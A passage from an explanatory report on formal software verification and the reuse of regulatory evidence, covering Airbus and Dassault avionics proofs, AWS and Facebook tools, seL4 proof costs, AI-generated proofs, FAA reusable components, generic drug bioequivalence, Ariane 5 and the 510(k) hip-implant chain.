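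Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, suggests an easier method. He works for AdaCore, which sells proof tools for SPARK, a language based on Ada. Developers run their integration tests with the contracts checked as the program runs. If the compiler had changed the program's meaning, a contract that the tool had proved would very probably fail during the tests. They then rerun the tests with these checks off and compare the outputs. Moy thought no reasonable approach could show that a compiler preserves a program's meaning in every case. CompCert suggests this was too pessimistic for C, but it doesn't help SPARK developers.

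### What Airbus and Dassault gained

Airbus first used unit proof in production in 2002, for the A380. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) reports that unit proof replaced unit testing for one critical application and changed only the design and unit-checking phases of development. DO-178B had no rules for unit proof, so Airbus had to get the certification authorities to accept it as an alternative method. To satisfy them on coverage, Airbus used proofs and reviews to argue that its set of properties was complete. Airbus later used unit proof for parts of the software on the A350 airliner and the A400M military transport.

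The early gains were limited. Engineers still wrote their designs informally and then spent a lot of effort preparing input for the proof tools. Verification had grown to about 70% of the cost of developing this software. Airbus responded with a new process in which the contract is the detailed design. Tools can turn the same contract into either a proof or a partly automated unit test, so engineers can test a function they can't prove.

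*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) reports results from the first two years. About 60 developers were working on three new products, which contained 3,315 C functions. They proved 98.5% of these functions and tested the rest. Only 10% of the functions needed loop invariants, and 2.3% needed an engineer to finish a proof interactively. The engineers had designed this software with proof in mind, so older code would probably be harder to prove.

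Dassault-Aviation used proof to check the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets against abnormal inputs. The software is typically about 50,000 lines of C and comes from a graphical model containing a few hundred assertions, which are statements that must always be true. Most require a value to stay within a certain range. Dassault's engineers had argued by hand that no input could break the assertions, because the company judged that testing would be costly and inconclusive. In experiments that began in 2004, Dassault proved about 85% of the assertions by abstract interpretation and the rest deductively.

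The manual argument took about one person-month for every release. Setting up the proof also took about one person-month and required a specialist, so Dassault saved no work on the first release. After that, the engineers who normally check the model could rerun the analysis themselves, saving roughly a person-month each time. On those figures, ten releases would take a little over one person-month instead of ten, unless a major change to the algorithms required the specialist again. Because the comparison is with a manual argument, it doesn't show that proof takes less work than testing.

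Airbus also seems to have gained most from unit proof when it changed existing code. When a programmer changes a function that has unit tests, someone may have to work out new expected results by hand and have them reviewed. With unit proof, the contract, loop invariants and saved proof steps already exist. If the function still has to do the same job, engineers can often keep the contract and rerun the proof automatically. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, say unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because it makes maintenance easier, but they give no figure for Airbus.

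The published numbers differ a lot in how much evidence supports them:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Airbus proved 98.5% of 3,315 C functions | The company's own count, reported in 2020 |
| Tools generated 78% of the design, code and unit-checking data for one Airbus component | Measured on a single example |
| Dassault saves about one person-month per release | The company's estimate |
| Airbus expects a 50% productivity gain in design and unit checking | Forecast from 2018 |
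| Airbus wants to cut the cost of that work by 75% | Target, not yet met in 2018 |

Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues acknowledged that they had "no definite productivity measures" behind the forecast. According to the 2020 results, projects kept to their schedules and Airbus saw the benefits it expected, but the results don't include how much time or money it saved. None of these figures shows how much sooner an aircraft received its certificate. Unit checking is only one part of the work, so even a large saving there might not shorten assurance time if something else was holding up the project.

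### Where proof falls short

A proof can show that code meets its requirements, but the requirements may be wrong. This is a serious limit in aviation, because Rushby found that faulty requirements cause essentially all failures of flight software. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX did what its requirements specified, and a proof would have confirmed that. People find such mistakes only by questioning the requirements, testing the whole system or flying the aircraft.

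Writing requirements formally can reveal some mistakes sooner. Brown, Delseny and colleagues argue that it forces engineers to settle questions they would otherwise leave until coding. On the air data computer, formal verification and review together found 16 errors, though the reviews may account for some of them. Engineers can also make new mistakes when they translate a requirement into formal notation, so a reviewer still has to check that the two versions mean the same thing.

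Airbus found that its developers sometimes wrote the code before the contract. A contract written after the code may simply describe what the code does, including its mistakes, just as a test written from the code would. The proof then succeeds without revealing the mistakes. Airbus planned stricter checks on how developers follow the process.

Unit proof can also miss faults between functions. Because the tool examines one function at a time, it won't detect that a programmer has misunderstood what another function does. Souyris and colleagues were working on proofs for groups of functions in 2009, but found no affordable way to prove a whole avionics program against its requirements. In the newer process, Airbus still uses integration tests for the high-level requirements.

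The proofs also rest on assumptions that engineers have to check separately. The example with y + 1 works only if the result isn't too large for the computer to store. Airbus uses a tool, Astrée, to rule out errors of this kind across a complete program. Airbus's proofs treat decimals as exact numbers, so the company uses another tool, Fluctuat, to show that rounding errors are small enough to ignore.

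Other limits are easier to notice. Airbus's contract language can't express that something will "eventually" happen, and its proof tool doesn't handle assembly code or some C code that uses linked lists. An engineer who can't write a contract or finish a proof knows it straight away and can usually write a test instead. This takes extra time but is much less dangerous than successfully proving the wrong property.

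Proof also requires skills that many engineers lack. In surveys, experts name lack of training among the main obstacles to using formal methods in industry, along with tools that are hard to learn and poorly maintained. Airbus gives each developer 12 days of training and continuous support from specialists, and some of its designs still needed more rework than expected. At Dassault, setting up the analysis required detailed knowledge of both the flight-control model and abstract interpretation.

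The industry has been slow to use DO-333. Moy wrote in 2017, five years after the standard's adoption, that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using it. He attributed this to a lack of agreement about how to apply it. The certification authority has since accepted Airbus's plans for its new process, but nobody seems to have published a count of other users, so it is unclear how widely the industry was using DO-333 by 2026. The US military research agency DARPA has funded a programme called PROVERS to make proof tools usable by ordinary developers without intensive training.

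## Formal methods in industrial software

Most software outside aviation never needs a certificate, so a team can decide how much to check mathematically. It can check a model of the design, run an automatic analysis over all of its code, or prove that a small core of the code is fully correct. Full proof has taken the most work by far. Proving one small operating-system kernel correct took more than 20 person-years, and re-proving it after some later changes took another year or more. AI systems can now write many such proofs, but it is still unclear who will check that the proved property is the right one.

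### What each method finds and costs

Model checking suits systems in which many computers exchange messages. Engineers write a simplified model of the design, and a tool tries every order in which messages could arrive or machines could fail. Each added machine multiplies the number of combinations. Ten machines with ten states each have 10 billion combined states, so engineers usually check a version with only a few machines. The tool checks only the model, and Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) point out that code can violate a design that passed.

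Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can handle very large programs and need little effort from programmers, but each tool checks only for particular kinds of fault. Full proof covers everything in the specification, but *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2019) calls it "very labour-intensive".

| | Model checking a design | Static analysis of all code | Full proof of a small core |
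|---|---|---|---|
| Finds | Sequences of events that break the design | Particular kinds of fault, such as crashes and data leaks | Any difference between the code and its specification |
| Misses | Coding mistakes | Other kinds of fault, and some of the kinds it looks for | Mistakes in the specification or the assumptions |
| Main cost | Writing and updating the model | Building and tuning the tool | 20.5 person-years for the 8,700 lines of seL4 |
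| Time | No figure from Amazon | 15 to 20 minutes per change at Facebook | About four years for seL4, then from days to two person-years per change |

### Amazon's design models

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, have used model checking since 2011, according to *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014). They began with TLA+, a language that resembles mathematics more than programming. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled to learn it. Many teams now use P, in which engineers describe a design as a set of machines that send each other messages.

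One team used P when it changed S3, Amazon's storage service. S3 could return the old version of a file just after someone had updated it. Amazon wanted every read to return the latest version, which required difficult changes to the index that S3 uses to find files. The team checked a model of the new design and found several errors early in development. Models have also helped engineers make products run faster. Engineers working on the Aurora database used one to find a safe way to save a change in 1.5 network round trips instead of 2.

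To connect the models to real programs, AWS built a tool in 2023 that compares the logs of a running system with its P model. The tool can only catch a mismatch in behaviour that actually occurs, so it doesn't replace a proof about the code.

AWS proves properties of code where a fault could let an attacker in. For Firecracker, which runs customers' virtual machines, engineers proved key properties of the code that handles a virtual machine's requests to devices such as disks. For Cedar, a language for writing access permissions, they proved properties of a version written in the language Dafny. Customers use a separate version written in Rust, so the engineers give both versions the same inputs and compare the results. Because the proofs cover only the Dafny version, the case for the Rust version still depends partly on testing.

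Brooker and Desai, who write as employees of the company, call the returns on this work excellent but don't say how many person-years it took or how much time it saved.

### Facebook's analysis of every code change

Infer, a static analysis tool, checks Facebook's mobile apps and much of its server code for faults such as crashes and memory errors. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes how it works. For each function, Infer works out a precondition and a postcondition, much like the contracts that Airbus engineers write by hand. It reuses this summary wherever the function is called, so it doesn't have to analyse the whole program again after a small change. In the encryption library OpenSSL, Infer found code that used a result without checking that there was one. The missing result came from a function several calls away, and Infer's explanation of the fault had 61 steps.

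At first Facebook ran Infer overnight on all its Android code and assigned 20 to 30 of the reported faults to programmers, who fixed almost none of them. Facebook then ran the same analysis on each code change while colleagues were reviewing it, and programmers fixed over 70% of the reported faults. (Facebook gave a figure of around 80% when it publicly released Infer.) The rate of false alarms had not changed, but programmers now received reports about code they had just written and didn't have to interrupt other work to deal with them. The analysis had to be fast, because a report that took an hour could arrive after the review had finished.

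Facebook's Infer tool has reported more than 100,000 faults that programmers then fixed before the code reached users. A second Facebook tool, Zoncolan, analyses 100 million lines of website code in under 30 minutes and detects 43% of the company's severe security bugs.

Neither tool shows that a program is free of faults. The Infer team had planned to prove that code contained no data races, which occur when two parts of a program use the same data at once and at least one changes it. Facebook's Android engineers needed help sooner, so the team gave up on proof and built a faster tool that could miss some races. Missing some races is reasonable for an app updated every week, but it would be much harder to defend for a driverless train.

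### Full proof on the Paris Métro

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with no drivers. Its developers used the B method for about 86,000 lines of safety-critical software. In the B method, engineers start with an abstract model and state what must always be true, for example that a train's doors are open only when it is standing at a platform. They add detail in stages until a tool can translate the model into code. At each stage the tool generates proof obligations, statements that must be true for the more detailed version to satisfy the earlier one. The tool proves most of these automatically, and engineers prove the rest.

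A post to a system-safety mailing list, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, reports how much effort other B projects took. One produced 158,000 lines of code and 43,610 proof obligations. Engineers had to help with only 3.3% of the proofs, about 1,440, which took 4.6 person-months.

That figure leaves out the work of building the models. On New York's Canarsie line, where the on-board software alone was bigger than all of line 14's, the post gives a fuller breakdown:

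| Task on the Canarsie line | Person-months |
|---|---|
| Writing the requirements formally | 28 |
| Refining them into code | 9 |
| Proof that needed an engineer | 9 |
| Functional testing | 9 |

About half of the effort went into stating what the software should do, and only a sixth into proving that it did.

There is less public evidence on how well line 14's software has worked. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) says the software has been reliable for over 25 years and quotes an official of the Paris transport operator calling it "almost perfect the first time". But CLEARSY sells the main tool for the B method, and a count of faults found in service would be better evidence than a testimonial.

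### seL4 and the cost of changing proved software

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls how every other program uses the computer's memory and processor. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how they proved it correct. They wrote an abstract specification of the kernel and a detailed prototype. They then proved that the prototype does only what the specification allows, and that the C code does only what the prototype allows. Most of the work went into invariants, statements that must remain true whatever the kernel does. One example is that every task in the queue for the processor is able to run.

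Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, including 9 for general tools that other projects could reuse. Testing and early use had exposed 16 faults in the C code before full-scale work on the proof began. The proof exposed another 144, many of them simple typing errors.

The total cost was $362 per line of code, and the team expected a similar kernel to cost $127 per line. The industry's rule of thumb for a demanding conventional security certificate is about $1,000 per line, and the certificate provides less assurance. Proof may therefore be cheaper for software that needs such a certificate, although a rule of thumb is a weak basis for comparison. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on seL4, says the cost is too high for most other software.

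The seL4 team also reported how much work it took to repair the proofs after various changes:

| Change to seL4 | Work to re-prove it |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation that took a day to write | 2–3 days |
| New command combining existing ones, also written in a day | Less than a person-week |
| Faster route for common messages | 5 person-months |
| New method of scheduling tasks | 9 person-months |
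| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5–2 person-years |

The size of a code change is a poor predictor of how much work it takes to re-prove the code. Adding single-use permissions affected less than 5% of the kernel's code, but the re-proving took 17% as much effort as the original proof. Until then, the kernel had let programs create and delete permissions only under tight restrictions, and many of the proofs relied on those restrictions.

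These costs discourage improvements. In 2014 the fastest experimental version of seL4 could deliver a message in 188 processor cycles, while the proved version needed 227. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, cites a review that called the proof "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel".

### Rerunning proofs automatically

The seL4 team, like Airbus, reruns its saved proofs automatically. After every change to the kernel, a system checks them all and identifies any that no longer work. If they all pass, the new version has the same guarantee as the old one, without anyone reviewing the proof again. Each rerun needs little more than computer time, however many years the first proof took. Byron Cook of AWS called this kind of automatic rerunning the most valuable aspect of formal verification, according to a summary of his talk on CPS-VO, a website for researchers.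 He also noted that TLA+ doesn't support it, because a TLA+ model is separate from the code.

The original proof can also reduce the work of proving new properties. The seL4 team had already shown that the C code follows the specification, so it could prove a security property of the much simpler specification and know that the code had it as well. Proving that programs can't alter data without permission took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimates is about a tenth of the work of proving it directly from the code.

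Rerunning a proof helps much less when a change affects what the software is supposed to do, because someone then has to revise the specification and the invariants. It also doesn't check new features that the specification doesn't mention. Sometimes a proof fails even though the software is still correct. Coq, a widely used proof tool, can name the assumptions in a proof automatically, and a small edit may change those names and break every later step that uses them. Updating a shared library can have a similar effect.

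Large specifications make all of this worse. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If so, a specification ten times as long needs a proof about a hundred times as long, while ten separate components that interact in simple ways need only about ten times as much proof as one. Teams that want to re-prove their software quickly therefore have good reason to divide it into small parts, but they then have to get the connections between the parts right.

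### Bugs in verified systems

Those connections are where bugs tend to survive. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

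| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network or disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that a client's whole request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Tools that run the proof | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
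| The proved protocols | 0 | |

Some of the bugs were serious. A client could make Verdi run an extra command by putting a line break in the name of a stored item, and Verdi would then return the wrong data to later requests. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a type of connection that can lose or repeat messages. A single lost message could leave a server returning out-of-date results.

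The study found no protocol bugs, which is good evidence that proof works, because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement and mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The study covers only three prototypes, so its proportions may not apply to commercial products. The faulty parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so ordinary testing is manageable. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts that detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

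Teams can also prove some of their assumptions later. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, some low-level code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Another two person-years of work extended the proof to the compiled program, so it no longer depended on the compiler.

### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs is an unusually safe task to hand to AI because a proof checker will reject a wrong proof whoever wrote it. As *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) explains, people therefore don't have to trust an AI model that writes proofs. The model's mistakes waste time and money, but they can't make a false statement pass as long as the checker works.

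The success rates have risen quickly. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (February 2026), an AI system proved 341 of 660 theorems from seL4 (52%), with up to 256 attempts at each. An earlier system had reached 27% on a different sample. By July, according to *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026), the leading system had proved 94% of the problems in VeriSoftBench, a collection of proof goals from projects on compilers, programming languages and verification tools. The seL4 and VeriSoftBench problems are different, so the rise from 52% to 94% is not a precise measure of progress.

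Specialised systems may not be necessary. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports better results from giving whole theorems to Claude Code, an ordinary programming assistant, than from earlier systems built for Coq.

Estimates of the cost of automated proof vary widely. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* reports an average of $0.36 per proof obligation on one benchmark and $1.03 on another, with proofs taking under three minutes on average. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* uses another system's average of $12.60 per problem to estimate that proving the 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals in seL4 would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. The kernel originally cost about $3.1 million to write and prove, or $362 per line, so automation at that price would save money, but not dramatically. Prices are still falling. *Cost-Efficient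 Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes a system that solved up to 100% of the problems on two of five benchmarks and cost up to 31% less than its strongest competitor.

AI could make the biggest difference to maintenance. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents proved properties of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, and updated the proofs for 26 new versions of its code. The median update took 35 minutes and two instructions from a person. Most of the code changes were mechanical, like the easier changes in the seL4 table. In the slowest update, which took 12.2 hours, the programmers had added a check to the code, so the specification had to change too.

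Whether writing the specification is now the slow step depends on how much human work the proofs still need. seL4's abstract specification took 4 person-months, and the proofs specific to the kernel took 11 person-years. If AI did nearly all the proving, a project like seL4 would be more like the Canarsie line, where tools already did most of the proofs and writing the requirements was the largest task. Nobody seems to have measured this on an AI-assisted project of that size.

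AI can also write specifications. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), AI agents turned a plain-language requirement into a specification, a program and a proof, and the program passed all 265 of its tests. But an AI model also wrote the tests, so one misreading of the requirement could have affected the tests as well as the specification, program and proof, like the swapped bits in the Airbus example. A person still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes the right behaviour. For seL4, that means reading 4,900 lines of formal logic.

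## Reusing evidence that a regulator has already accepted

When programmers change a program that has been proved correct, a computer can rerun the saved proof to check whether it still holds. Most safety evidence is harder to repeat. A drug trial tests one version of one product, and a manufacturer who wants to use the results for a later product has to show that they still apply. Regulators often accept such arguments, which is why a generic drug can go on sale after a study in a few dozen volunteers instead of years of trials. But the arguments can be wrong. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up because of software that had worked on Ariane 4, and an artificial hip reached US patients through a long series of comparisons with older hips, some of which had failed.

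The procedure is similar across industries. The regulator and manufacturer first specify exactly what the regulator accepted, down to the version number or formula, and the conditions under which the evidence holds. Anyone who wants to reuse the evidence shows that the new product meets those conditions, then tests only what is different.

| Scheme | Starting point | Condition for reuse | What still needs testing |
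|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable software component | One version of the component, accepted in a certified product | The code is unchanged and its listed assumptions hold | How it works with the new computer and other software |
| Qualified software tool | One version of the tool | The new project uses it within its stated limits | Whether it works in the new project's set-up |
| Generic drug | An approved brand-name drug | Same active ingredient, strength and form | Blood levels and manufacturing quality |
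| Drug platform technology | A technology used in an approved drug | Minimal differences in the new drug | The new drug's own safety and benefit |
| Change plan for medical AI | An authorised device and a list of planned changes | The change is on the list | The updated device, against agreed criteria |
| Substantially equivalent device | An older device that was legally on sale | Same intended use and no new kind of safety question | The differences, often only in a laboratory |

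### Reusable software components in aircraft

Avionics manufacturers that bought the same operating system each used to need their own approval for it, even if the code was identical. In Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005), Nick Bloom of the manufacturer Rockwell Collins said that moving software to a project under a different FAA office could take more than half the effort of the first certification. Staff at each new office had to learn about the software and ask their own questions.

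The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, 2004) offers a voluntary alternative. The component's developer claims full, partial or no credit for each applicable DO-178B objective, and lists the assumptions and evidence behind each claim. Full credit means that later users have nothing left to do for that objective. If any work remains, the credit is only partial, even if the developer has explained exactly how to do it.

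The developer of a library of trigonometry functions, for example, might get full credit for reviewing the design, because the design stays the same on every aircraft. The developer might get partial credit for testing, because the tests have to run again on each new computer, and would probably get no credit for showing that the library meets the requirements of the whole system, since those differ between aircraft.

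The developer then hands its evidence to the integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system. The package includes:

- the requirements, design, source code and compiled program
- test procedures and results, with a list of the tests to repeat
- instructions and limits for installing the component
- known faults, and any behaviour that could endanger the system around it.

A developer who wants to protect trade secrets can put some of this, such as the source code, in escrow, where the FAA can still inspect it. Frank McCormick, whose firm received the first acceptance letter under the scheme, told Aviation Today that a second user would see only the letter, a list of completed objectives and an explanation of the remaining work. The FAA's rules require the developer to give the second user more than that, although escrow reduces how much more.

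The FAA writes the acceptance letter only after it has approved a product that contains the component. The letter lists the component's version, the computer it ran on, its software level, the assumptions and any limitations. If a manufacturer later uses the component unchanged and within those limits, the FAA doesn't normally review the component's data again. It still checks how the component fits into the new system and whether it has caused problems in service.

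With a new processor or compiler, the requirements and design may still be valid, but the program could run too slowly or need too much memory, so the integrator has to check timing and memory and repeat the affected tests. If the component itself changes, the letter no longer applies to the modified version. The developer must work out which requirements, code and tests the change affects, and get the component accepted again as part of another project.

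New conditions can also invalidate evidence for unchanged code. Aviation Today gives the example of a graphics library designed for aircraft that never bank beyond 90 degrees. If its developer offers it for aircraft that do, the original tests don't cover the extra angles.

A fault in a shared component is present in every system that uses it, so the developer must keep a list of the component's users, and those users must report problems. If the FAA orders a safety fix on one of these systems, the component may lose its reusable status everywhere.

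The first applicant bears most of the cost, and competitors sometimes benefit. Bob Morris of LynuxWorks, which sells operating systems, estimated that one person could examine about 20 lines of code a day. At that rate, one person would need 5,000 to 10,000 working days to examine the 100,000 to 200,000 lines in the core of an operating system. BAE Systems considered the scheme for the flight controls of the S-92 helicopter and found that it would cost more than the traditional route. Its director of software engineering said he would be more interested if he had four or five similar applications.

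LynuxWorks got its letter, according to Aviation Week's *LynuxWorks has received an FAA*, and the FAA still listed the scheme as active in January 2026. But nobody seems to have published how much time the scheme has saved.

### Software tools that remove checks

An avionics company can also reuse evidence about the tools that write or check its software. DO-330, a companion standard to DO-178C, explains how to qualify a tool, which means showing that the company can rely on its output without checking it separately. The harm a faulty tool could do determines which of five qualification levels it needs. A code generator for Level A software needs the strictest, TQL-1, because it could put a fault into the aircraft. A tool that only measures test coverage could miss a fault but not create one, so it usually needs only TQL-5.

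SCADE KCG, for example, generates C code from a graphical model of the software. If programmers wrote the C by hand, reviewers would have to compare it with the low-level requirements, trace each part to a requirement and check that it follows the coding rules. With a generator qualified to TQL-1, a company can skip most of these reviews. The generator also saves time whenever engineers change the model, because the new code doesn't need a fresh review.

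Engineers still have to check the model, since the generator will carry any mistake in it into the code. They also have to test the compiled program on the aircraft's computer. The FAA doesn't issue a general certificate for a tool, so each project claims the credit separately, usually with evidence from the tool's vendor. The project must show that it uses the qualified version, with the right settings and only the modelling features that the qualification covers.

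### How generic drugs reuse clinical trials

US law lets the maker of a generic drug rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the brand-name drug is safe and effective, instead of repeating its trials. The generic must have the same active ingredient, strength and form, and its maker must usually show *bioequivalence*, meaning that the drug enters the bloodstream at about the same rate and in the same total amount as the original.

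In a typical study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both the generic and the brand-name drug, with a gap between them, and half take the generic first. Researchers measure the drug's peak level in each person's blood and total exposure over time, then calculate the average ratio of generic to brand. For both measures, the 90% confidence interval around that ratio must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for ratios, because 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25.

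Suppose 24 volunteers take part, and the generic's average peak is 95% of the brand's. Statisticians calculate the interval on logarithms of the blood levels:

ln(ratio) ± t × s × √(2/n)

Here *n* is the number of volunteers, *s* measures how much one person's result varies between doses, and *t* is a standard multiplier, about 1.717 for this study. If one person's peak typically varies by 20%, *s* is about 0.198:

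ln(0.95) ± 1.717 × 0.198 × √(2/24) = −0.051 ± 0.098

Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from 86% to 105%, so the generic passes on this measure. If one person's peak varied by 40%, the interval would run from 78% to 115%. The generic would then fail, even with the same 95% average, because the study would not have ruled out a true ratio below 80%. With 48 volunteers and the same average, the interval would narrow to 83% to 108%, and the generic would pass.

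The rule therefore doesn't allow a generic to contain 20% less drug, as people sometimes think. FDA staff reviewed 2,070 of these studies and found that generics differed from the originals by about 4% on average.

The method still depends on testing the right product. In 2006 the FDA approved a 300 mg generic of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL after its maker had tested only the 150 mg tablet. Testing the 300 mg tablet would have needed only a couple of dozen volunteers. Patients complained that the generic didn't work as well. The FDA eventually ran its own study of the 300 mg tablet, found that it was not bioequivalent to Wellbutrin XL, and had it withdrawn in 2012, almost six years after approval.

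### Reusing evidence about one part of a drug

Some new drugs share a major part with an approved one. For instance, several gene therapies might use the same vector, a modified virus that carries a gene into the patient's cells. In December 2022 Congress created a designation for these shared parts, called platform technologies. Under the U.S. Code's *Platform technologies*, an approved drug must already use the technology, and early evidence must show that other drugs could use it without harm to safety, quality or manufacturing. The technology must also be reasonably likely to make development and review significantly more efficient. The FDA has 90 days to decide on a request for the designation.

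The FDA's draft guide, *Platform Technology Designation Program for Drug Development* (2024), calls for "minimal differences" between the approved drug and the new one. For example, the two drugs might carry genetic sequences of similar size and come from nearly identical manufacturing processes, generally at the same site. The company could then reuse evidence such as shelf-life data or some of the earlier safety studies. Another company can use the data only with the owner's permission. The designation doesn't shorten the FDA's official review deadline, so most of the time saved has to come from gathering less evidence.

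AABB's *FDA Grants First Platform Technology Designation to Sarepta’s Viral Vector* (2025) reported in June that the FDA had granted the first designation to Sarepta Therapeutics for a vector called AAVrh74. Sarepta already used the vector in Elevidys, an approved treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and was testing it in a treatment for another form of muscular dystrophy. On 18 July the FDA revoked the designation after three patients treated with the vector had died, apparently of acute liver failure. It also halted trials of the related therapies. The agency said there was no longer enough evidence that several drugs could use the vector safely.

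Sarepta had disclosed the first death in March, before it received the designation. BioCentury's *As Sarepta loses platform designation, pathway’s future is uncertain* (2025) concluded that the revocation confirmed earlier doubts about granting the designation. The case also shows that evidence of harm carries over between products as readily as evidence of safety. Once the FDA suspected the vector, it had reason to stop the other trials without waiting for deaths in each one.

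In October 2025 the FDA granted a second designation, to Krystal Biotech, for a modified herpes virus. BioSpace's *Krystal Biotech’s FDA Platform Designation Pushes Limits of the Award* explains that the company's approved product treats a skin condition, while the new one is an eye drop, and that it is unclear how much the designation will help. The FDA's guide was still a draft in August 2026. Two cases are too few to show whether the scheme saves time.

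### Agreeing on changes in advance

An AI-enabled medical device may need frequent updates, and a significant change normally requires another FDA submission. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a *predetermined change control plan* in their original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without submitting again.

In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans, and its manufacturer expects to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan could specify which scans the manufacturer will use for retraining, which separate scans it will use for testing, and how many strokes the new version must detect. If an update misses that target, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The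 manufacturer also can't use the plan to add a different purpose, such as detecting tumours.

This moves the regulator's work to before the change is made, when no finished update is waiting for release. But it only covers changes the manufacturer can foresee and test. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised between April and June 2026. Twelve of the records, about one in seven, mentioned such a plan.

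### Why Ariane 5 failed with Ariane 4's software

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 broke up less than 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The official inquiry found the fault in the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, whose software was practically the same as on Ariane 4 (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

One part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more to realign the unit. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

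Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit format the software tried to store it in. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

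The developers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the load on the computer. They had reasoned that the other three could never grow too large. For the variable that caused the failure, this was true on Ariane 4's flight path. An Airbus engineer would call that flight path a precondition, and nobody checked whether it still held for Ariane 5.

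The reason for leaving the three variables unprotected was not in the source code, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find it among the project's many documents. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that path. The specification also didn't state the software's operating limits. Engineers had planned to include the real units in full-flight simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software substitutes, partly because they regarded the units as already qualified.

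After the accident, investigators ran the software with Ariane 5's actual flight data and reproduced the failure. Lions concludes that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed it before launch. The project had skipped the last step of the procedure, testing the difference, because it treated the earlier acceptance as covering the new rocket.

### How metal-on-metal hips reached patients

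Most medical devices that need FDA clearance in the United States go through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. The new device can use different technology if this raises no new kind of safety question and the manufacturer shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA (2026) describes this route as less burdensome than a full application, and manufacturers often don't need to run a clinical trial.

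The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and this chain of comparisons can go back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress created the system. The FDA had never assessed many of those early devices for safety.

The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial. As its metal ball moved inside its metal cup, the two could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. Researchers later traced the hip's chain of predicates through 95 devices and more than 50 years. Some were early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because patients needed repeat surgery too often.

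Small differences can add up along such a chain. If each new hip implant failed 5% more often than the one before, few studies would be large enough to detect the difference, but after ten steps the failure rate would be 63% higher than at the start. Makers of generic drugs largely avoid this problem because they normally compare each generic with the original brand, not with the latest generic. The choice of comparison also matters for the EU's provision on "similarly safe or safer" AI models.

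The length of the chain and the failed hip implants within it were both warning signs. The ASR XL also combined features from several predicates, so evidence about each feature didn't show how they would work together. Existing data was enough to discover all of this, but the clearance process didn't require anyone to check whether the older devices had worked.

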